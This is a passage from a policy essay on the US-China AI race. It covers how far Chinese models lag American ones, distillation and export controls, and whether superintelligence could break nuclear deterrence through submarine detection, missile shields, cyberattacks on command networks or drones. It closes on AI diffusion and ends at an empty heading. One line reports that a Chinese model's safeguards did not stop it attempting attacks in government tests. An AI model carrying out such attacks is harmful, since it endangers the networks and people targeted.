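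One could reasonably say that China had caught up in building web pages, but not in cyberwar capabilities. Of the 35 tests in Moonshot's own announcement, scaling01 counts 24 on vision and multi-step "agentic" tasks, and none on cyber, biology or long documents. The short estimate of 1.5 months has a similar bias towards coding and agentic tasks, which make up 58 per cent of the index behind it. On Epoch AI's index, which accounts for how hard each test is, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, adds that its preliminary score sits exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If so, Chinese models were improving at their usual pace, and Kimi K3 surprised people because of the tests they happened to look at first.

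### The models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings leave out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April as part of a restricted programme, so most leaderboards could not rank it. scaling01 estimates that it would have scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3 three months later.

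How much this hides depends on how the lag is measured. American models reached Kimi K3's current level about five months ago, and Mythos Preview does not affect that figure because models at that level were already public. The lag can also be measured by how long China will need to match the best American model. The trend for Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a 90 per cent range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone give just under nine months.

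If the lag were fixed, as in the previous section's model, the two questions would have the same answer. The answers differ because Mythos Preview jumped above the earlier American trend. The second answer is much less certain because it is a forecast, but it is more relevant to the race argument.

scaling01 also suspects that American companies were holding back still better models in July because of legal uncertainty about releasing them, and that their longer safety testing may hide another month of the lead. Neither point is easy to check. Safety features certainly do distort the picture that ordinary users get. The government testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to see what they could do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with no special access might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model.

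All these measurements predate the newest American models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. If a Chinese model had kept improving since Kimi K3 at Moonshot's pace of about 14 points a year, it would have scored about 160 by mid-November. American models reached that level five to seven months earlier, which is an ordinary lag, but the 14-point gap is nearly twice the average for early 2026 because American progress sped up. This estimate is rough because it starts from an unofficial score and Epoch AI's scores shift a little as it adds data.

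### How followers catch up

Followers can match a new method quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later and published its method. Once methods are known, matching older models takes less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a fifth of the computing power that went into GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the index, compared with about 126 for GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 four months before Kimi K2 Thinking, and it scored two points higher. xAI seems to have used over 100 times as much computing power as Moonshot, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

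Open weights save more work, because a company that downloads a competitor's model can skip the most expensive stage of training and start improving the model. Chinese companies have plenty of good models to start from, since they publish so many themselves.

Distillation is the most disputed shortcut. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers. Either way, the developer gets part of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research behind it. Anthropic says Chinese companies are closing the gap by doing this without permission, and has asked for tighter export controls (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic would profit from controls that hurt its competitors, so its claim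 alone would be weak evidence.

Kimi K3's uneven results offer some independent support. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so much weaker at hacking than at coding. American models block many questions about cyberattacks, so a company that copies their answers has few good examples to learn from. But Moonshot may have cared more about coding because customers pay for it. Developers can't distil a model they can't access, so keeping a model unreleased protects it from distillation, though not from theft.

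Theft and hiring transfer knowledge that never appears in a model's answers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms. Hiring is usually legal. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. There is no good public estimate of how many months either route saves Chinese companies.

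### What slows them down

China's main constraint is that it has far fewer chips than the United States. Export controls did not stop Moonshot from building Kimi K3, but the shortage also limits how many copies of it China can run.

Chinese companies have got round part of the shortage by renting American chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for access to large amounts of this computing power. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but it is late, partly because American defences against distillation have improved,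 and the new rule could delay it into 2027.

Slower releases lengthen China's lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last one. Between releases, the newest Chinese model gets older while American models improve. If releases slowed from every six months to once a year, the newest model's average age would rise from three months to six, adding three months to the average lag. Longer training runs or weaker models would add more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, but nobody has yet measured a gap of that size among the newest models.

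Scarcity also pushes companies to be more efficient. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Given the record of companies' own test results, that claim needs an outside check. If it is right, the controls will set China back less than the delays suggest.

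The delays are also evidence of how much Chinese progress has depended on American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the AI risk forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A follower that mostly copies would have to slow down too once it caught up, because it would have nothing left to copy, but one with enough chips and ideas of its own could move ahead. Today's lag in months does not show which kind of follower China is, and anyone who says that a pause would hand China the lead is assuming that China can advance on its own.

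### What is China trying to do?

Chinese policy gives only mixed support to the fourth premise, that China is racing for superintelligence or soon will be. Most official plans are about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

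Chinese companies also give away their best models. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download eleven days after announcing the model, as Michael Froman notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). A government that expected its best model to bring lasting dominance would probably have stopped the release. But open release is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win customers, and China could end the practice if one of its companies took the lead.

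Most evidence of China's frontier ambition comes from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Wu called AGI a certainty and only the starting point. Alibaba had already promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that the company's goal is AGI and that its problem is the supply of advanced chips, not money. Moonshot and Z.ai are building models of around three trillion parameters, and the expense suggests that they want to do more than copy.

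China's leadership has shown some interest too. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of what is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence". The Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, so the translation may overstate the ambition.

China clearly wants AI throughout its economy, and several of its companies want to build superintelligence. There is much less public evidence that its government wants superintelligence in order to dominate other countries. The same distinction between company and government goals applies to the United States, where OpenAI worked towards AGI for years before politicians took up the idea. The distinction is less reassuring in China's case, because the Communist Party can direct private companies more easily than Washington can.

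Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence began as a fiction, because Americans described a contest for decisive advantage that China had not clearly joined. The danger is that the fiction could become true. If American leaders say that the winner will dominate the world, and restrict China's chips for that reason, Chinese leaders have good reason to start racing. Evidence of Chinese ambition from after 2024 is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean that the American warnings were right or that China believed them and began racing in response.

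The "missile gap" shows how a mistaken estimate can drive a real arms race. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration still went on to build up a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and overtook the American one in number of missiles around the end of the decade. The doubt about China is mostly over what it wants, which satellite photographs can't settle the way they settled the missile count.

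Defenders of racing can answer Ó hÉigeartaigh with Aschenbrenner's point that China's present restraint is no protection. The Politburo could quickly decide to pursue superintelligence, while the United States would need years to build the power plants, chip factories and secure laboratories to respond.

But capacity takes years to build in China as well. If the Chinese government changed its mind tomorrow, it would still have a small share of the world's AI chips. Large new data centres are also hard to hide, so the United States would probably have some warning. It could watch for signs such as the state pooling scarce chips in one project or stopping companies from publishing their best models. The reply therefore supports keeping the ability to move fast more than it supports moving as fast as possible now. It is strongest where China could gain capacity without building it, for example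 by stealing a copy of a leading American model, which could happen without warning.

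## Could superintelligence overpower a nuclear-armed rival?

If the United States built superintelligence while China was months behind, China would still have nuclear missiles that can destroy American cities. The third premise of the race argument is that the United States could use its better AI to gain enough power to dominate China anyway.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country could use superintelligence to overpower a nuclear-armed rival only under two conditions. Its military capability would have to jump very quickly, because rivals could match gradual gains with their own AI projects. The country would also have to break nuclear deterrence, which depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance"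 would let a country subdue its enemies in most conflicts but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. The argument for racing depends on the greater advantage, a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel those deterrents too.

Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence to produce a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that better sensors will find submarines and mobile launchers, that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. His main evidence that technology can be this decisive is the Gulf War.

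The analogy to the 1991 Gulf War leaves out the step of turning ideas into weapons. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a lead in AI is at first only a lead in ideas. Victory also did not give the coalition control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States had a similar technological lead over North Vietnam and the Taliban, and lost to both.

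### Fearon's case for the nuclear revolution

The fullest reply to Aschenbrenner is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would be unlikely to undo the main effects of nuclear weapons.

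Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but nuclear weapons removed that step. Fearon compares earlier conflict between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

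To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that it could do either. He thinks that even a superintelligence couldn't predict a line of attack that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, or test a first strike in advance. He also thinks that it would still need factories, exercises and arguments between departments to turn a design into a working force.

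To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every weapon its rival could launch. Suppose it must destroy 100 submarines, launchers and silos, and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, its chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, that rises to 90 per cent, but one surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. Real failures would not be independent, because a single trick that fools the attacker's AI could hide many weapons at once.

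*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, shows why the odds matter so much. A nuclear first strike breaks even when the value of disarming the rival is

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of success, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost of acting. If I is small and π is 37 per cent, disarming the rival has to be worth about 1.7 times the damage that retaliation would do. If π is 99 per cent, it has to be worth only about a hundredth of that damage. The paper then assumes that the winner of an AGI race faces no credible second strike, so retaliation drops out of the calculation. Fearon's chapter is an argument against making that assumption.

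Parts of his case are weaker. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. Some of his other replies amount to saying that he can't see how something could be done, which is poor evidence about what a system much more intelligent than any person could do. His argument that an attacker must succeed everywhere is better, because it applies to any attacker, however intelligent.

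Other contributors to the collection disagree with Fearon mostly about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps thinks it comes from the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, and that AGI itself could make crises safer by simulating how they might unfold. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether such forecasts were good, because there is almost no data on nuclear crises to test them against. If Kreps is right about how well AI could predict, an attacker could also use it to estimate whether a first strike would work. Miles Brundage and Karl Mueller worry that states will attack because they believe a rival is about to neutralise their weapons, whether or not the rival could.

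### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm a rival, the leader would have to locate all the rival's submarines and truck-mounted missiles at about the same time and track them until its own weapons arrived. AI could help by combining faint signals from many sensors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, in a 2026 interview that they think mobile launchers are a natural target for AI, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read.

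Submarines are harder to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only using AI to process sonar recordings offered a real improvement, and a small one. Stefanick (2025) is similarly sceptical in *Undersea nuclear forces*. According to Winter-Levy's summary, he thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

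*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020), an earlier forecast from the Australian National University, instead concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to "evaporate" as detection improved over about 30 years. The forecasts differ partly because they cover different periods. All of them assume something like the normal pace of research. At Aschenbrenner's pace of ten years of progress per calendar year, 30 years of progress would take three. That is still much longer than a lead of several months, and it doesn't include the time needed to fill the oceans with sensors and underwater drones.

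The defender has cheap ways to respond that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries could even put them in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Qinghai Lake in China, where enemy navies can't go.

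Defenders do not always respond quickly, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says the tracking never came close to allowing a disarming strike, but it shows that a nuclear power can be vulnerable for years before it adapts.

### Stopping the missiles

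A missile shield would have to stop almost all of a large attack unless a first strike had already destroyed most of the enemy's weapons. Missiles fired between the United States and China or Russia fly at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive within 30 minutes, and can each release decoys that look like warheads on radar.

Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defense system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from reliable data about the decoys, and rivals can hide their decoys or feed it false data during missile tests.

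The best recent argument that a shield could work comes from Pimpale (2026), who argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has survived because breaking it is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. AI would reverse this if it cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

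Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would not be enough in this example, because the interceptor would still cost $1 million, as much as the missile, and a decoy would cost less than either. The accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale examined also suggest that a tenfold cut would be difficult. Research and overheads make up between about half and 70 per cent of their spending, so removing both would reduce costs by a factor of only two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper production, which Pimpale thinks is possible because the price of many parts also mostly pays for engineering work. An instrument that helps a satellite find its orientation, for example, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

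Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. After the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia began developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. Fearon points out that countries could also smuggle small devices into enemy territory in advance. A national shield also needs thousands of interceptors and a network of satellites, so rivals could watch it being built and would have years to prepare.

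### Disabling the chain of command

A cyberattack could be much faster, because it needs no new factories. The leader would break into the networks that warn of an attack and carry launch orders, then block the orders for long enough to destroy the weapons. In the government tests covered in the previous section, the best American models could already take over a simulated company network that had no defenders.

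Nuclear command networks are probably among the best defended in the world. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Fearon recommends separating these networks from the internet more strictly, encrypting their messages heavily and keeping printed code tables. The leading country's AI might find more weaknesses than its rival's AI could repair, but it couldn't test an attack on the real network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to rely on a model of the network, whose details are secret.

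Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if an attack wiped out its leadership.

Fearon thinks that even a successful cyberattack would have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government, though the cyberattack could give it time to do so. He is more worried about conventional war, where a country that could shut down an enemy's communications and protect its own might gain a large advantage for a while.

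### Armies of drones

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could strike command posts and nuclear weapons too quickly for the defender to react. To disarm a country by themselves, drones would have to reach every silo, launcher and submarine undetected. Ukraine showed in 2025 that part of this is possible when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers at their airfields. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest nuclear forces to hit, and Russia still had its missiles and submarines.

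Drones could change conventional wars much sooner. They helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that the technology will favour the defender once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where sensors can detect them. If drones overwhelmed a nuclear power's army, its leaders could still threaten to use nuclear weapons before they lost the capital.

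Billions of drones would also take a long time to make. AI could design one in a day, but the leader would still need factories, motors, batteries and explosives, and a military organisation that knew how to use the drones. Aschenbrenner argues that robots will build the factories, but the robots would have to be built first, so the early doublings of production would probably be slow compared with a lead of several months.

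### Outgrowing the rival

Aschenbrenner also thinks that AI could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year and that the leader's economy would be far larger than its rivals' within a decade at most. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year becomes about 14 times as large in ten years. If the two economies started out equal and the rival's did not grow at all, the gap would then be about the same as today's gap between the United States and Russia, which Winter-Levy puts at 15 to 1. It would be far smaller than the gap of about 1,000 to 1 between the combined economies of the United States and South Korea and that of North Korea. Despite these gaps, the United States has not been able to dictate to Russia or North Korea on matters they consider vital.

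A huge economy could still pay for the other routes to a strategic monopoly. A country 14 times as rich as its rival could afford a missile shield even if each interceptor cost several times as much as the missile it stopped. Growth is therefore one of the more plausible routes, but it is also the slowest, which gives the rival years to adopt the same AI and start growing too.

### The timing test

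The leader's advantage is decisive only if the leader can turn its AI into usable power before its rival catches up. Otherwise, the rival will have equally good AI before the new weapons are ready, and can use it to find and fix the weak points in its own forces.

If the rival is seven months behind, most of the routes fail. Suppose a missile shield normally takes five years to build and AI cuts that by 80 per cent. The shield would still take a year, and the rival would catch up five months before it was finished.

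The test is too strict if the rival can't protect itself as soon as its AI catches up. If it then needs C months to build countermeasures, the leader has L + C months. For example, if the rival needed a year to build quieter submarines, a leader with a seven-month lead would have 19 months to finish its own system. Pimpale's argument implies that C could be very long, because a country with weaker AI would pay far more for each countermeasure than the leader would pay to defeat it.

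The test can also be too generous. Countermeasures such as decoys don't require better AI, so a rival that sees the leader launching large numbers of satellites can start on them immediately. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened country adapts, whether or not its own AI improves.

Mueller and Brundage, both writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, disagree about how fast armed forces can absorb new AI. Mueller expects major armed forces to take more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. Brundage expects competition to make such delays intolerable and thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. Brundage may well be right about software, because an army can copy a program as soon as it trusts it.

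The routes most likely to pass the test are therefore the ones that need little new hardware, namely cyberattacks and the use of AI to search intelligence that the leader already collects. The second is especially worrying because rivals might not notice the change. A leader that combined the two with its existing missiles might within months be able to destroy far more of an enemy's land-based weapons than before, but it would still have to find the enemy's submarines.

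### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was once years ahead of its rival with a revolutionary weapon. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. During those four years the United States did not gain control over the Soviet Union, or even stop it from consolidating its hold on eastern Europe. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin began in June 1948, while the United States still had the only atomic bombs.

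American leaders held back partly for political reasons. Winter-Levy says they did not think the public would accept a surprise nuclear attack on a recent ally, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Some people did argue for using the nuclear monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues note.

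There were military reasons too. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an atomic attack by advancing into western Europe. In the timing test, L was about four years, and Soviet spies had helped shorten it. B was longer, because the United States needed many more bombs and bombers before it could hope to disarm a country as large as the Soviet Union.

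The US nuclear monopoly after 1945 is an imperfect guide to superintelligence. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can help design its successors, so an AI lead might grow, while a nuclear lead could only shrink. A superintelligent system might also find ways to disarm a rival without killing large numbers of people, which would remove one of the main reasons for restraint. But China has nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945, and a lead of several months would be much shorter than the four years the United States had then.

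Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says the United States used its lead in nuclear weapons to build an international system against their spread, and could do the same with AI. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, almost two decades after the US nuclear monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate it. By then both countries had concluded that they were safer if fewer others had the bomb.

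### Being able to strike and being willing to

Lalwani doubts that any leader would simply accept that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, because China might have fooled the system and there would be no way to test a plan to destroy the weapons. Acting on the AI's conclusion would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on a prediction. Winter-Levy adds that leaders have a clear idea of what nuclear war would be like, but only a vague idea of life in a world where another country had won the AI race.

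The answer depends heavily on how much damage the attacking country's leader would accept. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons achieves little, because the other 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long been based on a different view, called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A president who took that view could be tempted by an AI-enabled first strike even if some enemy weapons would survive it.

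More accurate weapons could also reduce the expected death toll that discourages a disarming strike. Pimpale argues that precise, low-yield warheads could destroy missile silos with little or no fallout, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He also thinks the leading country could gain enormous bargaining power just by credibly threatening to disarm its rival.

The threat works only if the rival believes it. North Korea has ignored American threats for decades, partly because it doubts that the United States would risk a nuclear war over most of their disagreements. A disarming capability would make such threats less dangerous to carry out and therefore easier to believe. China could also detect the capability much more easily than a president's reluctance to use it, so it would have to plan for an attack even if no American leader would ever order one.

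## What is an AI lead worth if capability levels off?

Disarming a nuclear power would take far better AI than either country has today, and capability may level off before AI gets that good. If it does, the leader's advantage would shrink over time and could never become decisive, but it could still be worth a lot of money, and some of the benefits would last.

AI could still be useful if its capability levelled off. Suppose that by 2029 AI can write most software, read medical scans, draft contracts and break into badly defended networks, but still needs people to choose research directions and run large projects. Then improvement almost stops. American companies reached this level first, and Chinese companies followed seven months later. A hospital in Ohio and one in Sichuan can buy about equally good software for reading scans, and both will spend years working out how to use it.

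Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, thinks AI already looks a lot like this. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that models are becoming commodities, which buyers choose mainly on price. He says the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year of 2026 scored within a few per cent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much. He puts the American lead at two to three months, shorter than most of the measurements covered earlier. But a plateau would make his description more accurate, because Chinese companies would have years to catch up on the harder tests where they are still well behind.

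### What being first buys

The country that first gets a strong hacking model can use it to attack others or to repair its own software, and the repairs bring the longer-lasting benefit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Claude Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. If Chinese models match Mythos Preview in March 2027, as their trend suggests, Firefox will have had a head start of eleven months. At April's pace, that equals about 18 years of bug-fixing at the 2025 rate. The pace can't last, because the model will run out of bugs it can find, but by then an attacker with an equally good model would also find few. Programmers will still introduce bugs as they add code, however, and a water company that never installs the repairs won't benefit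 from them.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) worries about who else will get a model as capable as the leading American one. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a June 2026 interview, he put China eight months behind and said that even a lag of 12 or 15 months would soon end. If a Chinese company then published an equally good model, every criminal group in the world could download it. For defenders, the lead is mostly a limited period in which to prepare for that.

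Using the lead to attack brings benefits sooner than using it to defend, but they fade faster. Spies can copy secrets during the lead, and the rival can't undo that. They can also leave backdoors in the rival's networks, but once the rival has an equally good model, it can find and close most of them. The lead may also be shorter than it looks. Graylin cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

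The leader's extra revenue would probably disappear within months of the rival catching up. Customers pay more for the best model only while cheaper ones can't do the job. Mallaby described companies that, after looking at their AI bills, began sending simple questions to cheap models and saving the expensive ones for hard problems. If the best models stop improving, cheap models can handle more and more of the hard problems. The leader would also have many competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. One of them, DeepSeek, was little known before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025. The leader would still keep whatever it had bought with its early profits, such as data centres and power supplies.

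Influence over customers and technical standards can last for years, but only where switching is difficult. Customers can easily switch models. The American search company Perplexity lets subscribers choose a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and Graylin reports that the coding company Cursor built its own model on it. Leaving a cloud provider is harder because a company has to move its data and retrain its staff. Anthropic therefore wants American infrastructure in place around the world before Chinese companies get there. But in Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, Huawei and Alibaba win customers in poorer countries by offering cheap data centres, older chips and second-tier models. If they can do that, winning those customers doesn't depend on having the best model first.

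*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) makes a similar point about African developers, who choose models on affordability, access and agency. American companies are at a disadvantage on agency because they can cut off their users, which nobody can do to a customer who has downloaded an open-weight model. Mallaby recounts that when the US government told Anthropic to stop supplying Mythos to foreigners, the company cut off all users, including Americans.

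### Diffusion instead of invention

If both countries soon have similar AI, the balance of power between them depends on how well each uses it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has the best-developed theory of how this works. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers. These keep improving, have uses across the economy and combine well with other inventions. Before the current race began, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) had already likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to a weapon.

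Ding argues that spreading a new technology matters more to a country's power than inventing it. The country that spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its economy becomes more productive than its rivals, even if someone else invented it. The usual theory concentrates instead on "leading sectors", and holds that a country rises by inventing the most important new products and dominating the industries that make them. In Ding's account, successful diffusion depends mainly on skills. A country needs some brilliant inventors, but many more ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a textile mill or a bank.

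Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through American businesses, and the United States stayed ahead.

Electrification shows why diffusion takes so long. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They did not supply half of it until about 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same overhead shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order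 of the work. That took new buildings and a lot of electricians. A seven-month head start in 1882 would have made almost no difference to a change that took four decades.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, Ding says electricity took decades to transform armed forces too, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

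### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

AI can spread faster than electricity did because the networks it needs are already in place. A company can start using a new model on the day of its release. Graylin reports that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has more than 100 million daily users. But using a chatbot is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than redesigning the factory around electricity.

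Ding argues that the rebuilding will still be slow, citing an experiment at OpenAI, one of the companies most eager to do it. Three engineers there built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-generated code, and their main job became designing the AI's working environment and checking its results. Ding reasons that if three enthusiasts needed time to adjust, a whole economy or army will need much longer. But the experiment also supports the opposite view, since the engineers did build the product.

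Anthropic expects militaries to adopt AI quickly, and says a government could field a new capability such as autonomous targeting "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that this claim relies on a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, and that people have overhyped the role of AI in drones. The American record so far is more consistent with Ding's view. According to Graylin, approving a model for classified military work can take more than 12 months, and American planners reportedly used a 20-month-old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the 2026 operations against Iran.

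Delays like these can cancel a lead. Suppose China's models are seven months behind America's and its armed forces need 12 months to put a new model into service. The AI they use is then 19 months behind the American frontier. If American forces are using a 20-month-old model, Chinese forces have slightly better AI, even though American labs are seven months ahead.

The most important difference from electricity is that AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as rewriting a company's old software and teaching the staff to use the new version. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this possibility in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of Ding's book. Ding accepts that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if it speeds up its own development. How much this matters depends on where capability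 levels off. If it levels off high, AI could do most of the technical work of adoption, but Mallaby thinks people would still slow it down. Companies would argue over who pays when the AI makes a mistake, and customers would have to agree to the use of their data.

The electrification case is therefore a better guide to what matters than to how long AI will take to spread. Even if AI spreads four times as fast as electricity did, taking ten years instead of forty, a seven-month lead is only about 6 per cent of that time.

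Other reviewers doubt how much governments can learn from Ding's theory. Daniel Drezner objects that it works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. The theory is also hard to act on, since few politicians will spend money on benefits that arrive decades later. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had far fewer people, a limit that does not apply to China. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's, compared with about 65 per cent for China's now. Japan was therefore a serious challenger, but Kang still has a point about the future, because China has much more room to grow. Explanations like his are hard to rule out with only three industrial revolutions to study.

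### Leading in what?

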